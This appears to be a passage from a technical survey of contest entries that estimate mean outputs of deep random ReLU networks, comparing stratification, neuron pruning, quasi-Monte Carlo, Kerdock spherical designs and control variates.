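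The target values also have to be accurate. skibidi toilet rescales the second layer's pre-activations to their exact variances. In an experiment where these variances were deliberately set wrong by 0.195 per cent, the final error rose 4.2-fold, because an error shared by every sample does not average out.

Moment matching also doesn't combine well with every set of inputs. Some contestants replaced random inputs with designed sets whose directions are already balanced to a higher degree. ely2sh found that whitening the first-layer activations of such a set made the error 2.65 times worse. In ely2sh's view, this is because whitening moves the points and can push them across the boundaries where neurons in later layers switch on or off. *BCH Orthogonal-Array Cubature for Deep Random ReLU MLPs* reports that a covariance correction helped an earlier sampler but hurt its designed one.

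### Stratification and Latin hypercubes

Stratified sampling divides the possible inputs into groups, called strata, whose probabilities are known, and fixes how many samples come from each. Suppose that stratum j has probability pⱼ and that the output has mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ² within it. The total variance then splits into a part within the strata and a part between them:

v = Σ pⱼσⱼ² + Σ pⱼ(μⱼ − μ)².

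Under proportional allocation, stratum j receives pⱼN samples. The estimate is the average of the stratum means weighted by pⱼ, and its error is Σ pⱼσⱼ²/N. The variance between strata no longer contributes, so the error is never larger than plain Monte Carlo's. Optimal allocation makes the number of samples proportional to pⱼσⱼ, which gives more variable strata a larger share. This reduces the error to (Σ pⱼσⱼ)²/N, which is lower than under proportional allocation unless all the σⱼ are equal.

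For a first-layer neuron, the inputs can be split into one stratum with z < 0 and one with z > 0. The neuron's output is always 0 in the negative stratum and has variance 0.363σ² in the positive one. Proportional allocation has an error of 0.182σ²/N, exactly the same as antithetic pairs, which also put half the inputs in each stratum. Optimal allocation puts every sample in the positive stratum and halves the error again. But this allocation works for only one neuron, because the inputs that activate another neuron lie in a different half of the space, and the same sample has to be used to estimate all 256 outputs.

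Dividing every coordinate is infeasible in 256 dimensions, because cutting each one at zero gives 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, strata. The contest's budget allows about 65,000 passes, or roughly 2¹⁶, which is enough to cut 16 coordinates once each, with one sample per stratum. A cut at zero removes 64 per cent of the variance that is linear in that coordinate. The infinite-width formula gives the whole linear part as about 11 per cent of the variance at depth 32, and since the coordinates matter equally on average, 16 of them account for a sixteenth of that part. Sixteen cuts would therefore reduce the error by less than half a per cent.

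Stratifying a few well-chosen dimensions is still possible. One candidate is the length of the input, but a bias-free network's output can be averaged over length exactly. Another is the input's position along a few directions computed from the weights, but a few directions may not capture enough. amalgonim found that it takes 117 directions to account for 90 per cent of the network's linear response at individual inputs, although the average response is concentrated in about five. Rotating a set of evenly spaced inputs to line up with the main directions also made the set less accurate.

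Latin hypercube sampling stratifies every coordinate separately. It cuts the range of each coordinate into N slices of equal probability and places exactly one of the N inputs in each slice, with a fresh random order for every coordinate. This takes little more computation than plain sampling in any number of dimensions. For large N, it removes the variance from the part of the output that is a sum of functions of single coordinates, but not the variance from interactions between coordinates.

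Few measurements of these methods on networks have been published. amalgonim found a gain of 1.14 for Latin hypercube sampling, close to the 1.12 expected if the linear part is 11 per cent of the variance. amalgonim also reports that stratification did not improve the entry. Whitening does better because it fixes the covariances between coordinates. In amalgonim's tests on evenly spaced inputs, whitening gained nothing when it corrected only the variances of single coordinates.

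### Spending computation on the undecided neurons

The methods so far lower the variance per sample. An estimator can also use the weights to reduce the computation per sample. After 32 layers the activations of any two inputs are almost parallel, so many neurons are on the same side of zero for nearly every input. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing, and one that is always on is a linear function of the layer before it, so only the remaining neurons need a ReLU evaluated for each sample.

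Stewart and Xie (2026), in *Structure-Aware Estimation for Random ReLU MLPs*, built submission 319341 on this observation. Their program first estimates each pre-activation's mean m and standard deviation σ from the weights, ignoring correlations between neurons. It labels a neuron "dead" if m/σ is below −3, "on" if it is above 3, and "kink" otherwise. A pilot run on the first part of the sample, which the main run reuses, then checks the doubtful cases. In one random network of the contest's shape, all 256 first-layer neurons were kinks. Layer 16 had 29 dead neurons and 29 on, and layer 32 had 73 dead, 77 on and 106 kinks.

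The main run leaves out the dead neurons and takes their means from the analytic pass. In the last two layers it also treats the on neurons as linear, so it can combine their weight matrices once instead of evaluating them for every sample. Many of the remaining neurons rarely fire, so the program sorts neurons by how often they fire and skips most of the multiplications by zero. It uses a fast matrix multiplication algorithm for the dense part.

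As a result, Stewart and Xie could use 84,992 samples, whereas the full budget would allow a plain sampler about 65,000. Their *Phase I Submission* reports a raw error of 2.18×10⁻⁷ and an adjusted score of 1.551×10⁻⁷, which implies that the program used about 71 per cent of the budget. Each sample therefore took a little over half the compute of a full forward pass. The samples were antithetic quasi-Monte Carlo points, so the low raw error is not all due to the classification.

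amalgonim had considered the same saving and rejected it, on the grounds that neurons fire on half of all inputs on average at every depth and that none are always on. The inference is wrong, since equal numbers of dead and always-on neurons would give the same average. By amalgonim's own count, 46 per cent of neurons fire on less than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of inputs.

*Private-Safe Structural Monte Carlo for Wide Random ReLU MLPs*, a later entry, gives a cleaner measure of the gain. It starts from a whitened antithetic sampler with an adjusted score of 2.91×10⁻⁷. Removing inactive neurons and treating the last layer similarly lowered the score to 1.73×10⁻⁷, an improvement by a factor of 1.7.

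Most of the remaining error is in neurons that are on. Stewart and Xie found that these accounted for 74 per cent of the squared error in the last layer, undecided neurons for 25 per cent and dead neurons for under 1 per cent. Neurons that are on have outputs about nine times larger, and their error was nearly all sampling variance. Treating a linear neuron exactly does not remove this error, because the neuron passes on any error in the means of the previous layer.

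### The danger of removing too much

Neurons that fire only occasionally can also be removed, but the error can then rise abruptly. ely2sh ran a pilot of 1,024 inputs, removed every neuron that fired no more than a threshold number of times, and measured the final error on ten networks. With a threshold of 1, the program kept an average of 214.7 neurons per layer. Up to a threshold of 8, the error stayed between 2.24×10⁻⁷ and 2.48×10⁻⁷. At 16, the layers were only 7.2 per cent narrower than at 1, but the error was 2.08 times as large. It rose to 1.89×10⁻⁶ at 32 and to 1.30×10⁻⁵ at 64.

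Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a neuron has a Gaussian pre-activation with standard deviation σ and fires on 16 of 1,024 inputs, its mean output is about 0.006σ. Omitting even this small amount can matter, because a raw error of 2.3×10⁻⁷ corresponds to a typical error of only 0.0005 per output. The removed activations are never negative, so leaving them out shifts the next layer's inputs in the same direction every time. This bias recurs at every layer where the program removes neurons.

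The safe threshold is uncertain. *Private-Safe Structural Monte Carlo for Wide Random ReLU MLPs* keeps any neuron that fires at least once in 1,024 pilot inputs. Requiring two firings looked promising in a small test, but a larger test showed a bias.

A program can also compensate for the neurons it removes by adding their estimated means to the next layer. Baltsat (2026), in *Metered dead-compacted Kerdock cubature with exact compiler reductions*, does this, removing a neuron only if m/σ is below −3 and the neuron never fires in a pilot of 1,652 inputs. Tests still found 1,989 cases in which a removed neuron fired on some inputs, but the removals changed the outputs by a mean square of only 1.1×10⁻⁹, less than half a per cent of the entry's raw error, and cut computation by 14 per cent. Compared with Stewart and Xie's entry, Baltsat's had an 11 per cent higher raw error but used 17.5 per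 cent less compute, and its adjusted score was 7 per cent better.

These savings depend on the architecture far more than those from antithetic pairs, which need only a symmetric input. Stewart and Xie repeated the classification on other random networks of the same size. The smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU produced no neurons that were strictly dead or always on. Batch normalisation, which recentres each neuron's pre-activation, left all 256 last-layer neurons undecided. So did the pre-norm residual blocks common in modern architectures, which normalise a layer's input and add the layer's output back to the original input. In those networks, Stewart and Xie's estimator reduces to ordinary sampling.

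## Spreading inputs evenly: quasi-Monte Carlo and spherical designs

Whitening corrects a random batch after it is drawn, whereas quasi-Monte Carlo starts from points placed to cover the space evenly. Random points leave gaps and clusters, so an average over N of them has a typical error of order 1/√N. In one dimension, N evenly spaced points reduce this to order 1/N for any reasonably well-behaved function. A similar improvement is much harder to achieve for a network with 256 inputs.

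### Discrepancy and scrambled Sobol points

The theory deals with points in a unit cube, where each of the d coordinates lies between 0 and 1. (To turn such a point into a Gaussian input, a program applies the inverse of Φ to every coordinate.) Take any box with one corner at the origin, and compare the fraction of the points inside it with its volume. The largest difference over all such boxes is the discrepancy D of the set. The Koksma–Hlawka inequality then bounds the error of the average:

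|(1/N) Σ f(uᵢ) − ∫ f(u) du| ≤ V(f) · D.

The variation V(f) measures how much f rises and falls across the cube. Random points have a discrepancy of order 1/√N, while the best known constructions achieve order (log N)ᵈ/N.

Sobol sequences are the most common of these constructions. The first 2ᵐ Sobol points are balanced in the sense that, for many ways of cutting the cube into boxes of equal volume, every box contains the same number of points. Owen scrambling randomly permutes the binary digits of the coordinates, which preserves this balance and makes each point uniformly random in the cube. The average is then unbiased, and repeating the scrambling independently lets us estimate the error. For any function with finite variance, the mean squared error eventually falls faster than 1/N.

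### Why the rate may not appear at 256 inputs

The expression (log N)ᵈ/N rises until log N equals d, and only then starts to fall. With d = 256, that takes about 10¹¹¹ points, while the Phase 1 budget allows about 65,000. The inequality gives no guarantee for these networks anyway, because their output is unbounded over Gaussian inputs and an unbounded function has infinite variation.

Quasi-Monte Carlo has still worked well on financial problems with hundreds of inputs, where the bound is useless. The usual explanation is that these problems have low effective dimension. Any function with finite variance is a sum of a constant, functions of single coordinates, and interactions among two or more coordinates, and the variances of these parts add up to the total variance. The effective dimension is the smallest s for which the parts involving at most s coordinates account for nearly all the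 variance, typically 99 per cent. Under another definition, it is the smallest s for which the parts involving only the first s coordinates do so.

A random network has a high effective dimension in both senses. All 256 coordinates matter equally on average, so no small group of them is enough. In amalgonim's breakdown, even-degree terms of degree four and above accounted for 26 per cent of the variance, and nearly all of these terms involve at least four coordinates. Quadratic terms accounted for another 18 per cent, but there are 32,640 pairs of coordinates, and 65,000 points cannot be spread very evenly over the planes of all these pairs at once.

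Wu and colleagues tested Sobol points on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256. The points improved on plain Monte Carlo by a factor of only 1 to 10, usually less than the team's analytic estimator did. Sobol points should do best on the narrow networks, which have few inputs.

Spreading inputs evenly gives only a small gain on the contest's deeper networks. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi compared several point sets on 50 networks of width 256 and depth 32. Mirrored, scrambled Sobol points reduced error by a factor of 1.7 relative to independent random inputs. In a separate test by skibidi toilet, mirroring and a fixed input length alone reduced it by a factor of 1.45, so the evenness of the points probably contributed a further factor of less than 1.2.

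### From Gaussian inputs to directions on a sphere

Sobol points are even with respect to the coordinate axes, which have no special role in a random network. A better approach uses the symmetry of the input distribution. As the previous section showed, the mean output of a ReLU network without bias terms is the mean input length E[r] times the average output over directions. The output scales with the input because multiplying by a positive number does not change which entries ReLU sets to zero at any layer.

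Length and direction are independent because the density of a Gaussian input depends only on its length. The mean length is

E[r] = √2 · Γ((n+1)/2)/Γ(n/2).

Γ is the gamma function. The remaining average is over directions, or equivalently over the surface of a sphere in 256 dimensions. This removes only one of the 256 dimensions, but mathematicians know some very even sets of points on spheres. The reduction does not work for networks with biases, layer normalisation or smooth activation functions.

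*Fixed-strength spherical designs* (2025) defines a spherical t-design as a finite set of points on the sphere such that every polynomial of degree at most t has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. The six corners of a regular hexagon form a 5-design on the circle, and the twelve corners of an icosahedron form one on the ordinary sphere. If a low-degree polynomial approximates the network's output well, the output's average over a design should be close to its average over the whole sphere.

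### Building the Kerdock design

Several contestants used a 5-design in 256 dimensions that derives from the Kerdock code, an error-correcting code.

The construction starts with an orthonormal basis of 256 unit vectors at right angles to each other. For any unit vector u, the squares of its inner products with the basis vectors add up to 1, by Pythagoras. The average of (u·b)² over the basis is therefore 1/256, the same as its average over the whole sphere. Combinations of these squares, for different u, give every homogeneous polynomial of degree two, so the basis averages all of those exactly too. Adding the negative of every vector cancels all odd-degree terms. ely2sh found that leaving out the negatives made a combined measure of error and compute 119 times worse.

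Degree four is harder because the average over a single basis depends on u. Over the whole sphere, the average of (u·b)⁴ is 3/(256 × 258). Over a single basis, it is 1/256 if u is one of the basis vectors, but only 1/256² if u is equally close to all of them. The design evens out this difference by combining many bases that are mutually unbiased, meaning that any two vectors from different bases have an inner product of 1/16 or −1/16.

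One of these is the coordinate basis, whose vectors each have a single 1 and 255 zeros. In every other basis, all entries must then be 1/16 or −1/16. The Walsh–Hadamard matrix H, a 256 × 256 array of 1s and −1s with perpendicular rows, gives such a basis when divided by 16. Flipping the signs of whole columns keeps the rows perpendicular, so every pattern c of 256 signs gives a basis, H·diag(c)/16. Two patterns give mutually unbiased bases only if their entry-by-entry product has inner product 16 or −16 with every row of H. Few pairs of patterns pass this test, but the Kerdock code provides 128 patterns for which every pair does. Baltsat verified all 8,128 pairs by computer.

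There are 129 bases, including the coordinate basis, which is the largest number possible in 256 real dimensions. Each basis has 256 vectors, so counting every vector and its negative gives 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 directions.

A short calculation confirms that the set is exact at degree four. Without the negatives, there are 33,024 vectors. The average of (b·b′)⁴ over all pairs b and b′, including each vector with itself, is at least 3/(256 × 258), and it equals that value only if the set is exact at degree four. For a given b, the vector itself contributes 1, the other 255 vectors in its basis contribute 0, and the 128 × 256 vectors in other bases contribute (1/16)⁴ each, or ½ altogether. The average is therefore 1.5/33,024, which equals 3/(256 × 258).

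The design therefore averages every polynomial up to degree five exactly. Any 5-design in 256 dimensions needs at least 65,792 points, so this one is within 0.4 per cent of the minimum.

Running 66,048 ordinary forward passes would exceed the Phase 1 budget by about 2 per cent. A program can bring the total just under the budget by multiplying by H in eight rounds of additions and subtractions, which takes about a sixty-fourth of the usual computation in the first layer.

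The error still depends partly on chance, because the design can be rotated to any orientation relative to the network. ely2sh found that the error on a single network varied by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4 over ten rotations. No rotation was reliably good. skibidi toilet reported a 17.7 per cent gain from choosing the best orientation for a fixed set of 50 networks, but attributed the whole gain to selection from noise.

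### The error that remains

A function on the sphere splits into parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The design averages the parts of degree one to five, and all higher parts of odd degree, to exactly zero, which is their true average. The even parts from degree six up remain. They are always present because no polynomial can reproduce the kink in a ReLU.

skibidi toilet measured how much of the variance they carry by comparing three samplers with 66,048 points each. The error multiplied by the number of points was 0.0420 for plain Monte Carlo, 0.0290 for mirrored random directions of fixed length and 0.0185 for the Kerdock design. The design's total gain was therefore 2.3. Of the variance that mirrored directions leave, about 36 per cent was in degrees two and four, and about 64 per cent in degree six and above. (amalgonim's figures would put the latter share at no more than 59 per cent.)

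In these higher degrees, the design does little better than random directions. For degree six, the relevant measure is the sum of (u·v)⁶ over all pairs of points. Each point contributes 1 when paired with itself and 1 when paired with its negative, so any mirrored set of 66,048 points has a sum of at least 132,096. The Kerdock design's sum is 132,354, or 0.195 per cent more. A set would need at least 2.86 million points, 43 times as many, to be exact at degree six.

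### The gain from the points and the gain from cheaper arithmetic

skye_nygaard used all 129 bases in submission 320802. The entry's raw error is 2.7 times lower than the reference sampler's 6.47×10⁻⁷, and its adjusted score is 4.2 times lower. The score gains more because the entry used only 64 per cent of the budget.

Experiments on 100 development networks separate the two improvements more clearly, and show that the better points and the faster arithmetic contributed almost equally. A randomised quasi-Monte Carlo sampler had an adjusted score of 3.46×10⁻⁷. Switching to the Kerdock design lowered the score by a factor of 1.53, to 2.26×10⁻⁷. A faster matrix multiplication method then lowered it by a further factor of 1.54, to 1.46×10⁻⁷, and left the raw error at 2.28×10⁻⁷.

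Other entries with nearly the same points confirm how much the arithmetic matters. These are results on the public test networks:

| Entry | Bases | Raw error | Budget used | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skye_nygaard | 129 | 2.42×10⁻⁷ | 64% | 1.55×10⁻⁷ |
| Baltsat | 129 | 2.43×10⁻⁷ | 59% | 1.44×10⁻⁷ |
| ely2sh | 128 | 2.30×10⁻⁷ | 47% | 1.08×10⁻⁷ |
| skibidi toilet | 129 | 2.05×10⁻⁷ | 42% | 0.86×10⁻⁷ |

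The raw errors are within 20 per cent of each other, but the best adjusted score is little more than half the worst. On 100 new networks, skibidi toilet's entry had a higher raw error of 2.60×10⁻⁷ and an expected score of 1.07×10⁻⁷.

A raw error of this size does not require a Kerdock design. Stewart and Xie's quasi-random sampler reached 2.18×10⁻⁷ by running more passes that each took less compute. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the entry behind *BCH Orthogonal-Array Cubature for Deep Random ReLU MLPs* had an even lower raw error, 1.55×10⁻⁷. Its points form an orthogonal array, a set of sign vectors in which any four coordinates show all 16 combinations of signs equally often. But it used 112,000 directions, and its error multiplied by that number is 0.017, slightly worse than the 0.014 to 0.016 of the entries in the table.

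Using only part of the Kerdock design saves compute but increases the error by more than the smaller number of points explains. skibidi toilet found that 97 bases had 1.44 times the error of all 129. The smaller number of points explains a factor of 1.33, and the rest comes from losing exactness at degree four. skye_nygaard reports a much larger factor of 1.83 with 96 bases. Almost all of the excess appears between 96 and 129 bases, since from 32 to 96 the error falls nearly in inverse proportion to the number of points. One possible reason is that skye_nygaard had chosen the orientation of the full design on development networks, which may have lowered the full design's error in this test. The test weights were also stored at reduced precision.

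This is a serious limitation for Phase 2. At width 1,024 the complete design has 513 bases and about 1.05 million directions, but the budget allows only 65,536 ordinary passes, enough for 32 bases. By the same calculation as above, the degree-four error with 32 bases would be about 94 per cent of the error with random directions. The 32 bases would still be exact at degrees two and three, but whitened antithetic pairs already are.

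### How close to optimal the design is

Several proofs show that the Kerdock design is optimal or nearly so, each in a different sense. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024), in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds*, proved that Kerdock arrangements of this type are optimal spherical codes in up to 1,024 dimensions, meaning that no other set of equally many points has its two closest points further apart. This result does not bound the error of an average.

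skibidi toilet calls its estimator "provably near-optimal" on the strength of the degree-six calculation. That proof is short and easy to check, but it covers only mirrored sets and only one degree, and degree six is a minor part of the remaining error. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the contestant kaileh57 put it at 14 per cent for infinitely wide networks.

kaileh57 also has the most general claim. No fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can have an expected error more than 0.0233 per cent below that of the Kerdock design. The proof uses a linear-programming bound and a computer calculation with guaranteed rounding errors, and kaileh57 published the commands for checking it. skye_nygaard's project had produced a similar claim, but skye_nygaard declined to rely on it because no human had reviewed the computer-assisted part.

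Even if kaileh57's proof is correct, it applies only to the average error over infinitely wide random networks of depth 32. It covers points fixed in advance, and does not rule out points or weights that depend on the network, negative weights, or corrections from an analytic estimator. In the contest, real networks differed from the infinite-width average. The raw error of kaileh57's own entry was 14 per cent below the theoretical prediction, though the public test networks are also easier than average.

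### Why the design works

The low error does not depend on the points forming a 5-design. ely2sh attributed it to that property until an audit found that the submitted set was not a 5-design, because it had only 128 bases and lacked the coordinate basis. Adding the missing basis reduced the error by only 0.9 per cent, about what one would expect from 0.8 per cent more points.

ely2sh concluded that mutual unbiasedness is the real reason, and proved a theorem to support this. For infinitely wide ReLU networks of any depth, mutually unbiased bases have the lowest expected error among all sets that combine the same number of orthonormal bases with their negatives. The expected error is a sum over pairs of vectors, and each pair's contribution is a convex function of the squared inner product. For two orthonormal bases in 256 dimensions, these squares always average 1/256. The sum of a convex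 function with a fixed average is smallest when all the values are equal, and mutually unbiased bases make them equal.

The two explanations differ less than they appear to. With 128 bases, the average in the degree-four calculation is only 0.5 per cent above the minimum, compared with 66 per cent for randomly oriented bases. The 128 bases are therefore almost a 5-design, because they are mutually unbiased. Adding the missing basis would make the design exact, but it would remove very little degree-four error.

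ely2sh tested the theory on 200 networks held back for the purpose, with 16 random versions of each point set. Team Puffi's comparison used 50 networks that it had already examined. The table gives each set's error relative to that of 128 Kerdock bases at depth 32.

| Point set | ely2sh, predicted | ely2sh, measured | Team Puffi, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random inputs | – | – | 2.36 |
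| Mirrored, scrambled Sobol points | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Randomly oriented bases | 1.19 | 1.29 | – |
| Walsh–Hadamard bases with random signs | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| 128 Kerdock bases | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 129 bases | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The studies agree about Sobol points but not about the last basis, the coordinate basis, which reduced the error by 19 per cent in Team Puffi's comparison. Such a large effect is hard to believe because this basis has a weight of only 1/129 in the average. To produce it, the basis's error would have to be almost exactly opposite to that of the other 128 bases in nearly every network. The two sets in Team Puffi's comparison probably also differed in some other way. ely2sh's experiment is also much larger and averages over orientations.

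The choice of points matters more in shallow networks. In ely2sh's infinite-width predictions, mirrored Sobol points have 3.1 times the error of 128 Kerdock bases after one layer, 2.5 times after four and 1.2 times after 32. Iterated for four layers, the same formula predicts a gain over plain Monte Carlo of about 9 for the complete Kerdock design and about 4 for Sobol points. That would bring the Kerdock design close to the low end of the analytic estimator's range of 10 to 100 at this depth. No one has published a measurement of the design's gain at four layers, and at depth 32 the formula predicts a gain of only 1.6, while skibidi toilet measured 2.3.

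### Choosing weights for the bases

Each basis, together with its negatives, gives an estimate of the network's mean outputs, and the usual method averages the 129 estimates with equal weights. Equal weights are the best fixed weights when performance is averaged over all random networks, because every pair of bases is related in the same way. But for a particular network, some bases will give more accurate estimates than others.

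jamesrahenry, the contestant who compiled the census, reports that weights chosen with knowledge of the true means reduced the error about fivefold, and that the gain held up under cross-validation. He traces the finding to two write-ups, one by Team Puffi and the other by andrei_bulzan, in *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*. An actual estimator does not know the true means, and the information it does have was almost worthless for this purpose. In one of the write-ups, by his account, the correction it suggested was at an angle of 89 degrees to the one needed. The best possible step in such a direction removes cos²(89°) of the squared error, or 0.03 per cent. With more than a hundred dimensions, two random directions are typically within about five degrees of a right angle, so 89 degrees is no better than chance. In the other, the available information captured about 1 per cent of a possible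 gain of 96 per cent.

Team Puffi's own report describes a related experiment that selected bases instead of weighting them. On 40 networks, the first 38 of the 128 Kerdock bases had an error of 1.00×10⁻⁶. Using the true answer to choose 38 bases one at a time for each network reduced the error by a factor of 18, to 5.5×10⁻⁸. The best of 512 random subsets reduced it only to 2.4×10⁻⁷.

These numbers are weak evidence for a usable method because the search used the true answer to choose the subset. There are more than 10³² ways to choose 38 bases out of 128, so such a search can find a combination whose errors happen to cancel. Team Puffi treats the result only as evidence that good subsets exist, and not as evidence that anyone can identify them.

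It also tried to find them without using the true answer. At each step, it added the basis that brought the subset's average of some observable quantity, such as activations in early layers, closest to a reference value. These subsets matched the reference better, but their final error was not consistently lower. In one test with 30 bases, the error was about 1.4×10⁻⁶. Team Puffi attributes the lack of consistent improvement to later layers, which can rotate or recreate error that was removed at an early layer.

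## The case for combining them: an analytic approximation as a control variate

To choose good weights for its inputs, a program needs some indication of how far its estimate is off, and a control variate provides one. The program computes a second quantity with a known mean on the same inputs and measures how far that quantity's sample average is from the mean. If the sample averages of this quantity and the output tend to be too high or too low together, the program can subtract part of the measured error from its estimate of the output.

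### How a control variate works

Let Y be the network's output for a random input, and let X be another quantity computed on the same input, with known mean E[X]. Their averages over N inputs are Ȳ and X̄. The control-variate estimate is

Ȳ − b(X̄ − E[X]).

The bracket has mean zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed b. Its variance, multiplied by N, is

Var(Y) − 2b Cov(X, Y) + b² Var(X).

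This is a parabola in b, with its lowest point at

b* = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X).

Putting b* back into the variance gives Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)²/Var(X), which equals

(1 − ρ²) Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. The benefit falls off quickly as the correlation weakens. According to *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a chapter of a Monte Carlo textbook, a correlation of 0.95 is worth about ten times as many samples, 0.90 about five times and 0.70 only about twice.

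Suppose a single first-layer neuron has a standard normal pre-activation z. Its output Y = ReLU(z) then has a true mean of 0.399, and z itself can serve as the control. The covariance is ½ and the variance of z is 1, so b* = ½. If four inputs give z = 1.2, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the average of ReLU(z) is 0.625. The average of z is 0.55 when it should be 0, so the corrected estimate is 0.625 − 0.275 = 0.35. The correction reduces the error from 0.226 to 0.049. In general, it reduces the variance from 0.341 to 0.091, which is equivalent to using 3.75 times as many inputs. An antithetic pair improves on plain sampling by a factor of only 1.9. Subtracting z/2 from ReLU(z) leaves |z|/2, which is the same for z and −z, so the mirrored pass adds no information beyond what the control provides.

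The best coefficient b is usually unknown, but it is the slope of the regression of Y on X, so the program can estimate it from the sample. This adds a small bias, because b then depends on the same inputs as X̄. With several controls, b becomes a list of coefficients and ρ² becomes R², the share of the output's variance that a linear regression on all the controls explains.

### Why a single analytic value cannot serve as a control

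An analytic estimator returns one number, a, for the mean of an output. Since a is the same for every batch of inputs, its covariance with Ȳ is zero, and using it as a control cannot reduce the variance. If Ȳ and a differ, the gap may be sampling error or an error in a, and the program cannot determine which. If the program uses the output as its own control, with a as the assumed mean, the formula becomes (1 − b)Ȳ + ba, a weighted average of the two estimates.

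A useful control variate needs a quantity that varies with the inputs and an accurate value for its mean, called the centre. The forward passes can supply the quantity, and the analytic estimator can supply the centre. Choosing the quantity is difficult because those with exactly known centres tend to correlate only weakly with the output of a deep network.

### Polynomials of the input, and what whitening does

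For Gaussian inputs, the means of many polynomials are known exactly. Each coordinate xᵢ and each product xᵢxⱼ of two different coordinates has mean 0, and each square xᵢ² has mean 1. Hermite polynomials extend this to higher degrees.

*Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), a contestant's write-up of submission 326024, reports tests of such controls at depth 32. A linear function of the input, with coefficients computed from the weights, reduced the variance by a factor of 1.36. Hermite polynomials of degrees two and three gave a factor of 0.98, slightly worse than using no control. The contestant concludes that 32 layers leave too little connection between the output and polynomials of the input.

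But whitening, which also works on the quadratic terms, roughly halved the error at the same depth in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*. To first order, whitening is itself a very good control variate.

The simplest case is a batch whose mean x̄ is not quite zero. Shifting every input by −x̄ changes the average of a function f by about −Σ E[∂f/∂xᵢ]x̄ᵢ. For standard normal inputs, integration by parts gives

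E[∂f/∂xᵢ] = E[xᵢf] = Cov(xᵢ, f).

Since xᵢ has variance 1, this is also the best coefficient for xᵢ as a control. Shifting the inputs therefore has almost the same effect as applying all 256 linear controls with their best coefficients.

Whitening does the same for the covariance. Write the batch covariance as G = I + E, where E is small. Its Cholesky factor is then about I + A, where A is lower triangular and A + Aᵀ = E. Whitening replaces x by roughly x − Ax, which changes the average of f by about −Σ Aᵢⱼ E[xⱼ ∂f/∂xᵢ]. A second integration by parts turns the expectation into Hᵢⱼ, the mean second derivative of f with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ. (A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, but the average over Gaussian inputs still exists.) H is symmetric, so the whitened average is approximately

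f̄ − ½ Σ Hᵢⱼ(Gᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ),

where f̄ is the average before whitening, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Gᵢⱼ is the sample average of xᵢxⱼ and δᵢⱼ is its true mean, so every product of two coordinates is acting as a control. The coefficients are again the best ones. For two different coordinates, the product has variance 1 and covariance Hᵢⱼ with f, and the sum counts it twice at half weight. For a square, the variance is 2 and the covariance Hᵢᵢ, so the best coefficient is ½Hᵢᵢ.

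Whitening thus applies 32,896 quadratic controls without estimating any coefficients. A regression would have to fit that many coefficients for every output, from a batch of perhaps 10,000 inputs. The approximation leaves out products of two sampling errors, which cause whitening's small bias.

This may explain why Hermite polynomials did poorly. The write-up's notation suggests that each polynomial used a single coordinate, in which case they included only the 256 squares, less than 1 per cent of the quadratic terms. Similarly, amalgonim gained nothing from correcting only the variances of single coordinates.

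For the example first-layer neuron, adding z² − 1 as a second control lowers the variance from 0.091 to 0.011, so the linear and quadratic controls together remove 97 per cent of the original variance. They remove a much smaller share at depth 32, where more of the variance is in higher-degree terms.

### Averages from the middle of the network

Every forward pass computes the activations of all the layers, so the average activations at any layer can serve as controls with almost no extra computation. The closer the layer is to the output, the better its sampling error predicts the output's sampling error. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* reports that controls whose exact means were known reduced the variance by a factor of about 1.2 at the first layer and about 110 at the second-to-last layer. Only the last layer lies between the second-to-last layer's activations and the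 output, and most of its neurons stay on, or stay off, for nearly every input. The output's mean is therefore close to a fixed linear function of the second-to-last layer's means.

Past the first layer, though, the exact means are unknown. An analytic estimator can approximate them, but its errors build up with depth. Submission 326024 therefore took its controls from layer 6. It ran 6,000 inputs and used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, to predict the outputs from the layer's activations. To check that the gain did not come from fitting and correcting on the same inputs, it fitted the coefficients on half of them and corrected the average over the other half. The variance still fell by a factor of 2.39. With controls from late layers, the estimate was worse than plain Monte Carlo because the approximate means were too inaccurate.

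The centres would not have to be perfect to do much better. In another experiment the author moved the analytic centres part of the way towards the true means. At layer 12, removing 20 per cent of the centre's error was enough to beat the best result at layer 8. At layer 16 it took 38 per cent, and at layer 20, 42 per cent. But only the part of the error that the regression coefficients carry to the output does any harm. One learned estimator reduced the centres' overall error by 23 per cent but increased the harmful part by 11 per cent.

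The controls could also include nonlinear functions of the activations. Lam and Wang (2025) point out in *Control Variates Beyond Mean* that the ideal control based on X is the expected output given X, which need not be linear. For submission 326024, adding products of activations would have improved late controls by a further factor of 1.2 to 1.4 if the products' exact means had been available. But the mean of a product depends on the covariance, which the analytic pass estimates less accurately than the means. When centred using the analytic estimates, the quadratic controls did worse than the linear ones at every layer tested.

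### Estimating the centre with cheap samples

A program can also estimate the centre by sampling. Running an input only as far as layer k takes a fraction r = k/32 of the compute of a full pass, so the program can run more partial passes than full passes with the same compute. Methods that combine samples that take more compute with related samples that take less are called multifidelity methods.

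Suppose that n inputs go through the whole network and m others only to layer k. With the coefficient b*, the variance of the estimate is

v[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/m].

The total cost is n + rm full passes. If this must equal N, the best split gives

(v/N)(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√r)².

If r = 1, the squared factor is never below 1, so the method cannot beat plain Monte Carlo. It can beat it in early layers, where r is small. On three networks, *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* reports gain factors of 1.37 at layer 2, 1.11 at layer 8 and 0.84 (a loss) at layer 28. The analytic centre gave a gain of 2.05 at layer 8.

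This comparison is a little unfair to sampling, because the n full passes also go through layer k and can contribute to the centre. If M inputs reach layer k in total, n of which continue to the output, the cost is (1 − r)n + rM and the best variance is

(v/N)(√((1 − ρ²)(1 − r)) + ρ√r)².

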